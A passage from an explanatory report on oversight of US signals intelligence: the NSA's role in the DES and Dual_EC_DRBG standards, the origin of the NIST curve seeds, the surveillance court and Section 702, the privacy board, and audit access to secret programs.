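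The San Francisco judges quoted the 1996 study, which reported that vendors felt at the mercy of the export regulators and so had an incentive to keep their complaints quiet. An agency that can refuse a license without review also has influence over its critics. A small firm, or an industry without rich customers abroad, would have been in a much weaker position.

### The NSA and the DES cipher

The NSA still had influence over encryption after the export rules were removed, because encryption also depends on public standards. Companies usually build in whatever methods the government's civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has approved. NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988.

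In the mid-1970s the National Bureau of Standards chose a cipher from IBM as the first public encryption standard for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The bureau had few cryptographers, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. IBM's finished version had a 56-bit key, much shorter than the 128-bit key of its earlier cipher. It also had altered substitution tables, the part that does most of the scrambling, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how they had chosen them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the Stanford researchers who had proposed public-key cryptography, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. Many people also suspected that the tables hid a shortcut for breaking the cipher.

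The Senate intelligence committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had persuaded IBM that the shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. The committee published only a summary of its investigation, so skeptics could not check its findings.

The tables in DES turned out to be better than they looked. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had known of the attack in 1974 and had chosen the tables to defeat it. IBM had kept quiet after talking with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack. The secrecy therefore had a real purpose, but for about seventeen years it also left the public unable to tell that the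 worry about the key was sound and the worry about the tables was mistaken.

### How Congress's separation of powers came undone

In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that gave the NSA a leading role in protecting unclassified government computers. Congress objected to a secret military agency setting rules for civilian computers. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave that job to the National Bureau of Standards, which could draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

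In March 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how to carry out the Computer Security Act of 1987. It created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review security standards before the public saw them. Since either side could hold up a proposal, the NSA had in effect regained much of the power that Congress had taken away. The Office of Technology Assessment, which studied science policy for Congress, concluded in 1994 that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA more authority than the act had intended. NIST's small computer security staff also could not match the NSA's knowledge.

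The arrangement soon led to a new dispute. In the early 1990s NIST proposed a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic message. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) reports that the NSA had developed the method, and that supporters of the rival RSA method accused the agency of building in a back door, a hidden way to defeat the security. The accusers had a competing product to protect, and nobody has since found a back door in the standard. But NIST could not vouch for the design based on its own work. For the Clipper chip, too, the NSA designed the method and NIST issued the standard.

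### The generator with a possible trapdoor

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so programs create them with a random number generator. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys without attacking the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed. It was roughly a thousand times slower than the alternatives, and it relied on two constants, P and Q, whose origin nobody explained.

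P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose solutions can be combined by rules resembling addition. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but working backward to find the number is, as far as anyone knows, impractical. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things:

- it multiplies Q by s and publishes most of the result as its random output
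- it multiplies P by s and uses the result as the next secret s

Suppose that whoever chose the constants first picked a number e and then set P equal to e times Q. One block of output is s times Q with 16 bits missing, so that person can recover the full point by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying the point by e gives e times s times Q, which equals s times P, the generator's next secret. The person can then predict everything the generator will produce. Someone without e cannot do this, and cannot tell from P and Q whether anybody has it.

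In a short conference talk in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that a NIST standard could contain a trapdoor. They did not accuse the NSA of planting one, because their mathematics did not prove that it existed. The remedy was simple, since anyone could generate new points in a way that ruled out a trapdoor, but NIST left the standard unchanged. The standard described how users could generate their own points, but products seeking federal certification had to use the original ones.

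The concern had already come up privately in October 2004, when a contractor working on the standard told a NIST scientist by email that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q verifiably at random and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST released the email a decade later.

In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which described a program costing about $250 million a year that aimed, among other things, to influence commercial encryption standards. *The New York Times* reported that internal memos pointed to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using it. In December Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

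The NSA has never confirmed that it held the number e. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the agency inserted a back door, and most cryptographers would agree. The evidence is circumstantial but strong, because the leaked budget, the refusal to randomize Q and the design itself all suggest a back door.

Keeping the number secret may not be enough to make a trapdoor of this kind safe. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with the code of its firewalls. Researchers found that the firewalls used the generator with Juniper's own value for the constant Q, and that the intruders had replaced it with a different one. They did not need the NSA's secret to do this, and no customer noticed for about three years.

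NIST asked seven outside experts to examine what had gone wrong. One was Ronald Rivest, whose research grant the NSA had opposed in 1980. In July 2014 the experts concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. They urged NIST to hire more cryptographers, record where each part of a standard came from, and be ready to reject the NSA's advice. NIST had by then dropped the generator from its draft standard.

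Anyone could read this standard, and the only fact the public lacked was the origin of two of its constants. Outsiders identified the danger within about a year of publication, but only NIST could withdraw it. NIST took nearly seven more years to do so, and companies kept shipping products that contained the standard during that time.

### The seeds nobody could explain

The 2013 disclosures also cast doubt on a much more important standard, the set of elliptic curves for digital signatures that NIST published in 2000. The signatures that identify many websites depend on these curves. An elliptic curve is defined by a few constants, and a badly chosen curve can be easy to break. To show that nobody had picked the constants for a hidden reason, the designers put an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function and used the scrambled result to set the curve. The NSA supplied the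 seeds and did not say where they came from.

The procedure prevents anyone from choosing a curve directly, but not from trying repeatedly. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried a few million seeds, then published one that produced a weak curve as though it were arbitrary. Only evidence of where the seeds came from could rule this out. Steve Weis, a security engineer who investigated their origin, asked NIST for its records. His *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* includes the agency's 2019 reply that it had none.

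The best available account came from an NSA employee, who recalled that his colleague Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the original phrase, and volunteers used a great deal of computing time trying possible sentences.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that an AI model had found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated in under half an hour. Instead of a phrase, the NSA's programmers had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on many computers, and had started it from the clock. Each run produced candidate seeds in order, and the program kept those that gave a suitable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure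 himself and reproduced the published seeds. The seed for P-256, among the most widely used of the curves, came from a run started on August 16, 1997.

The result limits how much cheating was possible. Someone who could choose any second in 1997 and 1998 as the starting time, and any of the first sixteen suitable curves from each run, would have had about a billion options, since those two years contain about 63 million seconds. In 2017, Daniel Bernstein, the former plaintiff, and his colleague Tanja Lange described how an agency could exploit a rare hypothetical weakness through its choice of seed, but their method needed a trillion times as many options. A weakness common enough to turn up in a billion tries would have to affect an enormous number of curves, and cryptographers have found no such weakness in more than 25 years of public study.

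The procedure yields about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones, though a bug in the 1997 software is possible. The gap is no reason to renew the suspicion, because his estimate of sixteen curves per run already allows generously for it.

Specialists had mostly trusted the curves before this, and Valsorda considers the doubts harmful because they undermined confidence in sound systems. But the public had good reason to be wary. The same agency had supplied the generator's constants and the curves' seeds without explaining either, and outsiders could not tell from the numbers that the constants were probably rigged and the seeds were not. A short note explaining the seeds in 1997 would have resolved the doubts. By the time anybody asked NIST, it had no records, and the surviving recollection was wrong. The explanation came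 as engineers were preparing to replace the curves with signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

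## Who checked the surveillance programs, and what did they catch?

For more than twenty years after the NSA's founding in 1952, almost nobody outside the executive branch checked how often it intercepted Americans' communications. Congress built the present oversight system in the late 1970s, after learning the extent of the interception. Judges, legislators, inspectors and a board of experts can now read secret surveillance files, so their record is a good test of what overseers with such access can correct.

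### What the Church Committee uncovered

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied illegally on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up a temporary committee under Senator Frank Church, with its own investigators and the power to subpoena documents. The committee spent about fifteen months examining the agencies' files.

The committee learned that since 1945 the three main international telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of telegrams that entered, left or crossed the United States. By the early 1970s, analysts in the program, code-named SHAMROCK, were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. No judge had issued a warrant. The secretary of defense ended the program in May 1975, when investigators were already asking about it.

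In a related program called MINARET, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave the NSA the names of people whose messages they wanted. Between 1967 and 1973 the lists included about 1,200 Americans, many of them active in the civil rights or antiwar movements. Some of the names, including Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church himself, came out only in 2013, when the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel released an internal NSA history. An NSA lawyer who had looked into the program thought the people running it seemed to understand that it was "disreputable if not outright illegal".

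Until then, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees had overseen the agencies, and most preferred not to know much. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said in 1956 that the CIA was willing to talk but he was reluctant to ask. The Church Committee concluded that the executive branch had long watched people because of their political views rather than any real danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

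### A court that hears one side

The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, but it left open whether the same applied to agents of foreign powers. Congress addressed that question in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must now show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the telephone line or account it wants to tap.

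The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) hears the government's applications for surveillance orders. The chief justice chooses its judges, now eleven, from the ordinary federal courts. They sit in secret and usually hear only from the government, which can appeal if it loses. Targets almost never find out, so almost nobody appeals when the government wins.

Secrecy also shaped congressional oversight. Two permanent intelligence committees replaced the senior members who had preferred not to ask questions, and gained a legal right to be informed. Both the court and the committees were suited to a government that watched one suspect at a time and could fit the facts about that suspect in a file.

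### Collecting everyone's phone records

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some international calls and messages without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) court. Officials considered the FISA process too slow and claimed other legal authority. The NSA also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said.

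The White House decided who could know. The table shows when each overseer received an official account.

| Overseer | Informed | How |
|---|---|---|
| The four leaders of the intelligence committees | October 2001 | White House briefing |
| The FISC's presiding judge | January 2002 | Briefing, which he could not share with his colleagues |
| Other members of the intelligence committees | 2006 | Briefings after press reports |
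| The rest of Congress | 2010 | Classified paper that members could read in a secure room |
| Courts hearing public lawsuits | June 2013 | Official confirmation after a leak |

Briefing members of Congress did little to help them check the surveillance program. In July 2003, after a briefing, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and, because he could not consult his staff, was unable to evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the program continued.

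In May 2006 the government brought its collection of phone records under the court's authority. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FISC order a business to hand over records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that every American's call records were relevant, because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching the complete set. The court accepted this and renewed its orders about every ninety days. No judge on the court wrote an opinion justifying this reading of "relevant" until August 2013.

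The orders let an analyst search a number only with a reasonable suspicion that it belonged to a terrorist group. The analyst could then look at the numbers it had called, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, one search would reach 75 × 75 × 75 numbers, or about 420,000.

The NSA did not follow the court's limits. Every day it compared new records with an alert list that in January 2009 held 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the court's standard. The court learned of this when the Justice Department reported it, more than two years after the first order. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the privacy rules had been broken so often that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively", and he required the government to get the court's approval for searches while it fixed the problem. His order became public in September 2013.

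Members of Congress who knew about the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act could not explain it to voters. In a 2011 debate, Senator Ron Wyden warned that when Americans found out about it, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The Justice Department had prepared a paper for other members to read before that year's vote to renew the law, but the House committee did not share it with them. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong but could not correct it in public. Clapper later apologized for the answer, which he called clearly erroneous.

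### Lawsuits without evidence

Customers sued telephone companies in 2006 after newspapers reported on the programs. Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008, and the courts dismissed the cases.

The same 2008 law added Section 702 to FISA, under which the government collects foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged it at once. They had clients and sources abroad whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to avoid talking by phone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that their fear depended on several guesses: that the government would target their contacts, that it would use this law and not another, that the FISC would agree, and that the interception would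 pick up their own conversations. Plaintiffs had to show that injury was "certainly impending", but only the government had the information that would have proved it.

The government had assured the justices that somebody else could challenge the law, because prosecutors must tell a defendant when they use evidence from such surveillance. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. The Justice Department changed its practice after the ruling and gave the first notice in October 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a New York man who had already pleaded guilty to trying to support terrorists, received notice in 2014. In February 2025, a district court in his case became the first to rule that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American's communications. The government's failure to give notice had kept the question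 from the courts for years. The case was on appeal for the second time when the Congressional Research Service published *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*.

Later plaintiffs had better public evidence but still lost. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over the tapping of internet cables. Wikimedia's traffic is so large and widely spread that some of it almost certainly crossed a tapped link, and government documents already described the method. In 2021 an appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of interception for a trial, but ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in 2023.

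*FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) closed off another route to court review. Three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to record people because of their religion. FISA lets a judge privately examine surveillance records to decide whether the surveillance was lawful, and an appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, so the men were no longer guaranteed that a judge would privately examine the evidence.

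### How bulk collection ended

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a secret FISC order that Edward Snowden had copied. It required Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within a week. Because the order covered its own records, this time no one could call its injury speculative.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Judge Gerard Lynch found no justification for stretching the word "relevant" to cover every call in the country on the theory that some might matter later. He doubted that Congress had approved this reading when it renewed the law, because so few members had known of it. Weeks later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request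 only those connected to a particular search term. Bulk collection stopped that November.

The program ran for fourteen years, nine of them under court orders, and ended within thirty months of the leak. Courts and legislators had the power to stop it throughout, but most used that power only after the facts became public.

### What the surveillance court could see

From 1979 through 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. These figures, which critics took as proof that the court was a rubber stamp, count only final decisions. The court's lawyers first read a draft and relay the judge's objections to the government, which may then rewrite the application or drop it. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, told the Senate that this process led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months of 2013. Ordinary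 courts also approve almost every criminal wiretap that prosecutors request, because prosecutors rarely submit a weak application.

The judges still refuse some requests. In 2025 the court turned down a request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause for each account or line involved, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). It also rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking, then approved a revised version seven weeks later, after the NSA and CIA added stronger protections for Americans to their rules.

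A judge who hears only from the government can check its legal arguments more easily than its factual claims. In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that part of the NSA's collection under Section 702 was unconstitutional. The agency's equipment on the internet backbone captured bundles of messages whenever one message in the bundle involved a target, and some bundles held only messages between people in the United States. The NSA was collecting as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year through this equipment. The court had approved the collection since 2008 without knowing that it included these communications, until the government told it in 2011.

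Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major program. His ruling led the NSA to change its rules within weeks and later delete older data. The opinion became public in August 2013. The same pattern recurred in 2016, when the NSA reported that analysts had been running prohibited searches of the backbone data. The agency then stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, and Congress banned the practice in 2024.

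The USA Freedom Act tried to ensure that the FISC heard views other than the government's. The court must keep a list of outside advocates with clearances and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. These advocates helped to win an important ruling in 2018, when Judge James Boasberg held that the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data broke the law, partly because the bureau did not record which searches were about Americans. A review court upheld the record-keeping part of his ruling in 2019. But the judge decides when to call an advocate, the advocate has no client, and for many years routine wiretap applications, where the facts matter most, went unchallenged. A 2024 law now requires the court to appoint lawyers to review some of these applications.

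### The inspector general opens the files

The FBI obtained four successive FISC orders in 2016 and 2017, each from a different judge, to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported seventeen significant errors and omissions in the applications. Agents had left out that the CIA had approved Page as a contact, which would have made some of his meetings with Russians look less suspicious, and an FBI lawyer had altered an email to hide this. The lawyer later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the bureau to open the investigation, but he found the explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The department conceded that at least two of the four orders had been invalid.

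Horowitz then checked whether the case was unusual. FBI agents must keep a file with a supporting document for each fact in an application. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them. The other 25 contained an average of about twenty facts each that the file contradicted or did not support. Many of these errors were small, such as a wrong date. The Justice Department later judged two errors in the sample to be material and none serious enough to undo an order. The sample shows that a safeguard the judges relied on had been failing for years and that they could not have known, but it does not show that the FBI was spying on people without cause.

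The inspector general could see what the FISC could not because he had the underlying files and could question the agents. But from 2010 the FBI withheld some categories of records from him, and the Justice Department's lawyers supported the bureau in 2015. Congress settled the dispute with a new law in December 2016. The inspector general could recommend changes but not order them. The FISC could, and within days of the Page report it ordered the FBI to explain how it would make applications accurate. In 2024 Congress required applicants to certify that they had included any facts favorable to the target.

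Page was a public figure in a national controversy, and his wiretap had become public knowledge. An ordinary target would probably not have received such a review, and no inspector general had sampled the files this way before.

### Why the committees rarely press

The intelligence committees have better access to secrets than any other part of Congress, but the political scientist Amy Zegart found in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that they held fewer hearings and produced less legislation than other committees. She attributed this mainly to incentives. Intelligence brings few jobs to a member's district, attracts few organized interest groups, and gives members little to boast about because its successes are secret. House rules also limit how long most members may serve on the committee, so they tend to leave once they have learned the subject. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004. Other committees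 control most of the money, which weakens any threat to cut an agency's budget.

Her evidence is about effort, and a closed committee can do a lot of work that a count of hearings misses. Still, her evidence is consistent with the case of the phone records program. Some members of the Senate committee thought the program rested on a misreading of the law, but the majority supported it before and after the leak.

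The same Senate committee produced the most thorough investigation of an intelligence agency since Church's. It began after newspapers reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The committee's staff spent more than five years and read some six million pages on the CIA's detention and torture of prisoners after 2001. They concluded that the agency had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about how well the program worked. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the staff were using, and the agency's director apologized. The committee published a summary in December 2014, almost six years after President Obama had ended the program. The full report of about 6,700 pages is still classified.

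### The case that oversight was unusually dense

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that no earlier wartime president had faced as much scrutiny as George W. Bush and Barack Obama did after 2001. He points to military and agency lawyers, inspectors general, judges, reporters and advocacy groups, who together forced changes in detention, interrogation and surveillance. In his view, Obama kept so many of Bush's policies because these overseers had already corrected them and made them legitimate.

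As head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Goldsmith concluded in 2004 that part of the warrantless surveillance program was unlawful. That March the department refused to certify the program, and Bush changed it after senior officials, including the FBI director, prepared to resign. Congress and the courts had no comparable effect on the program at that stage.

The history supports Goldsmith's comparison with earlier wars. SHAMROCK ran for thirty years before any outsider found it, while newspapers reported parts of the post-2001 surveillance within five years. His argument is weaker on independence. The lawyers who acted in 2004 were political appointees whom the president could dismiss, and their objection stayed secret. They put much of the surveillance on a firmer legal basis, but part of that basis was the reading of "relevant" that the appeals court rejected in 2015.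 The press and advocacy groups were independent, but they relied on people willing to break secrecy law. In 2016 Goldsmith wrote that Snowden's leaks had in some ways helped the intelligence agencies, because the programs came out of the public debate with stronger legal support. Officials could have gained that benefit earlier by publishing their legal interpretation, without naming any targets.

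### The privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board on the 9/11 Commission's advice and made it an independent agency in 2007. The board has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and its members and staff can read classified files. It had no Senate-confirmed chair until May 2013, a month before the Snowden disclosures, so it missed nearly all of the phone-records program.

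In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on whether the NSA's bulk collection of phone records worked, a question no other overseer had settled in public. Officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities, about a dozen of which involved the phone records. After reading the classified cases, the board found no instance of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The closest to a success was the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group, and the FBI might have found him without the records. Three of the five members also concluded that the program was illegal and should end. The other two thought it lawful and argued that a tool that quickly rules out threats can be valuable even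 if it never uncovers a plot.

The board did not oppose surveillance in general. In July 2014 it unanimously found that Section 702 had produced valuable intelligence, and judged the core of that program lawful. In 2020 it examined the narrower phone-records program that had replaced bulk collection and that the NSA had already shut down. Between 2015 and 2019 the agency had spent about $100 million on the program and only twice obtained information from it that the FBI did not already have.

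The board can only advise. In an order reproduced by the legal research service Midpage, a federal district court noted that the board has no authority to "compel or otherwise bind" the executive branch. The board had influence because readers trusted that it had seen the evidence, and that trust depended on its independence.

In January 2025 the Trump administration asked the three Democratic members to resign and then fired them without giving a reason, leaving one Republican and no quorum. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains that the law gives members six-year terms but does not expressly stop a president from removing them. In May Judge Walton, who had caught the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled the firings unlawful because an expert watchdog could not do its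 job if the president could dismiss its members at will.

The appeals court in Washington put his ruling on hold on July 1, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. It thought the government was likely to win because Congress had not clearly limited the president's power to remove members. In December, another panel of the court upheld firings at two labor and employment boards whose members did have explicit protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025). The panel relied on the executive power those boards exercise, but the privacy board has almost none. LeBlanc's case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect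 the board.

The board kept publishing with only one member left. In September 2025 it reported that intelligence agencies had updated their policies as an executive order on privacy safeguards required, and ODNI now cites the finding. It may well be right, but the president had chosen not to fire the one remaining member, so the report cannot reassure skeptics as the 2014 reports could.

### Section 702 and its compliance figures

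Section 702 grew out of a disagreement between the government and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). In January 2007 a judge let the government choose whom to target abroad within approved limits. In May, when the order came up for renewal, the court insisted on approving each target itself. The Bush administration told Congress that this took too many resources and had created an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law in August and Section 702 the following July.

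The FISC now approves the surveillance system once a year instead of approving each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the categories of intelligence they want, such as counterterrorism, and submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the collected communications. If the court finds that the rules satisfy the law and the Constitution, the NSA and FBI themselves choose which email addresses and phone numbers to monitor, and American companies must hand over the communications. Each target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. There were an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, up from 268,590 two years earlier. Individual court orders covered 606 people and groups in 2025.

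The programs collect Americans' communications with targets, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans this affects. Agencies may search the data using an American's name or email address, and for years the FBI did so freely. In 2023 the government released a FISC opinion describing more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate and on people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020.

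The figures have since improved. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI's searches on Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. If that rate applies to all of the 2025 searches, about eighty broke the rules. The bureau's systems used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. Now the user must choose to include it, write a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. Congress put these changes into law in 2024.

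The fall is too large to be an accident of counting, and the new default is a good explanation for it. The compliance rate deserves more caution because Justice Department lawyers review the searches, and the FBI is part of the Justice Department. ODNI lists the department and itself among the program's "external" overseers, but both answer to the president. The court receives their reports and can demand explanations, but it does not run its own audits. The rate also measures only compliance with the current rules, while the main dispute is whether the rules should require a warrant. In 2025, a little over half of the FBI's search terms concerned people it was already investigating, for whom a warrant may sometimes have been possible. Another 786 were meant to protect the person named, such as a possible victim of hacking.

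Search counts may also become less informative. Guariglia (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee in June that privacy had long depended on the high cost of watching people, and that AI tools could cheaply combine Section 702 data with commercial data.

### The lapse of 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date from the start, which has forced regular debates that a permanent power would not require. The latest renewal ran out on April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass five-year and eighteen-month extensions, NPR reported, and Congress settled for ten more days. The House then approved a three-year extension, but the Senate did not take up that bill. On April 30, both chambers extended the law by about six weeks.

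Wyden used the deadline to ask for the release of a secret March opinion in which the FISC had approved new certifications. In exchange for the short extension, the leaders of the Senate committee agreed to seek its release within fifteen days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). Because the executive controls declassification, the senators could only send a letter. The opinion was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net.

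A Senate vote to extend Section 702 of FISA failed on June 5, with seven Republicans joining Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Besides privacy, the dispute by then involved President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence, one of the two officials who certify the surveillance. Democrats refused to support an extension while Pulte was in line for the post, and Trump tied his own support to an election bill, according to *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). Section 702 expired on June 12.

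Collection continued because, under the 2008 law, orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, dates the latest certifications to March 17, 2026, so surveillance can continue until March 17, 2027. The FISC keeps its authority over the program until then. In 2008, it ruled under a similar clause that a company must keep obeying an order after the law behind it lapsed.

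Supporters want Congress to renew Section 702 before the new members arrive in January. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and in November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees favored a quick renewal, while Wyden wanted major changes first. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected that doing so would avoid a proper debate on warrants.

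If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, which would be hard to manage for hundreds of thousands of foreigners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a June 6 letter from Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees. They urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could put the collection back on the president's authority alone, as in October 2001, without the FISC's annual review.

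## Can auditors and testers see inside secret weapons programs?

Auditors are supposed to find out where the money for a weapon went, and testers are supposed to find out whether the weapon works. Many hold high security clearances, so classification alone does not keep them out. In the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, their access also depends on laws that let officials spend money without receipts, halt an audit, or restrict a program to people on a list.

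### Spending without receipts

The Constitution requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of public money from time to time. The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 lets the CIA spend without regard to the ordinary laws on government funds. For confidential, extraordinary or emergency spending, a certificate signed by the director is enough to account for the money. An auditor who asks what the money bought may therefore receive only that certificate. The act also lets other agencies transfer money to the CIA, which makes their published accounts less exact.

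William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, sued after the Treasury refused to give him the CIA's accounts, arguing that the CIA Act of 1949 violated the Constitution. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against him five to four without deciding whether the act was constitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Richardson had no standing to sue because every other citizen shared any injury he had suffered. If that meant nobody could sue, Burger wrote, the Constitution had left the matter to Congress and the voters. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, writing that a person to whom the government owes a duty can ask a court to enforce it.

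Under Burger's answer, voters must judge spending they cannot see. Since 2007 Congress has required the government to publish a yearly total for national intelligence, but not how the agencies spend it.

### Who can stop an audit

The defense secretary can stop the inspector general from auditing operational plans, intelligence and other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must report such an order to committees of Congress within thirty days, and the secretary then has thirty days to send them the reasons. This gives Congress a record of formal orders, but not of any informal understanding about which subjects to avoid.

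GAO has weaker access to the intelligence agencies. It began auditing the CIA in 1959 and gave up in 1962 because the agency would not give it enough information. In 2010 Congress told the director of national intelligence to consult the head of GAO and write a directive on GAO's access. The directive, issued in 2011, instructs agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally excludes reviews of their core work, which it defines to include intelligence operations, analysis and funding.

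Congress has not always used the access it had. David Walker, the head of GAO, told a Senate hearing in 2008 that his office still had space at the NSA but left it empty because nobody in Congress was asking for audits there.

### Special access programs

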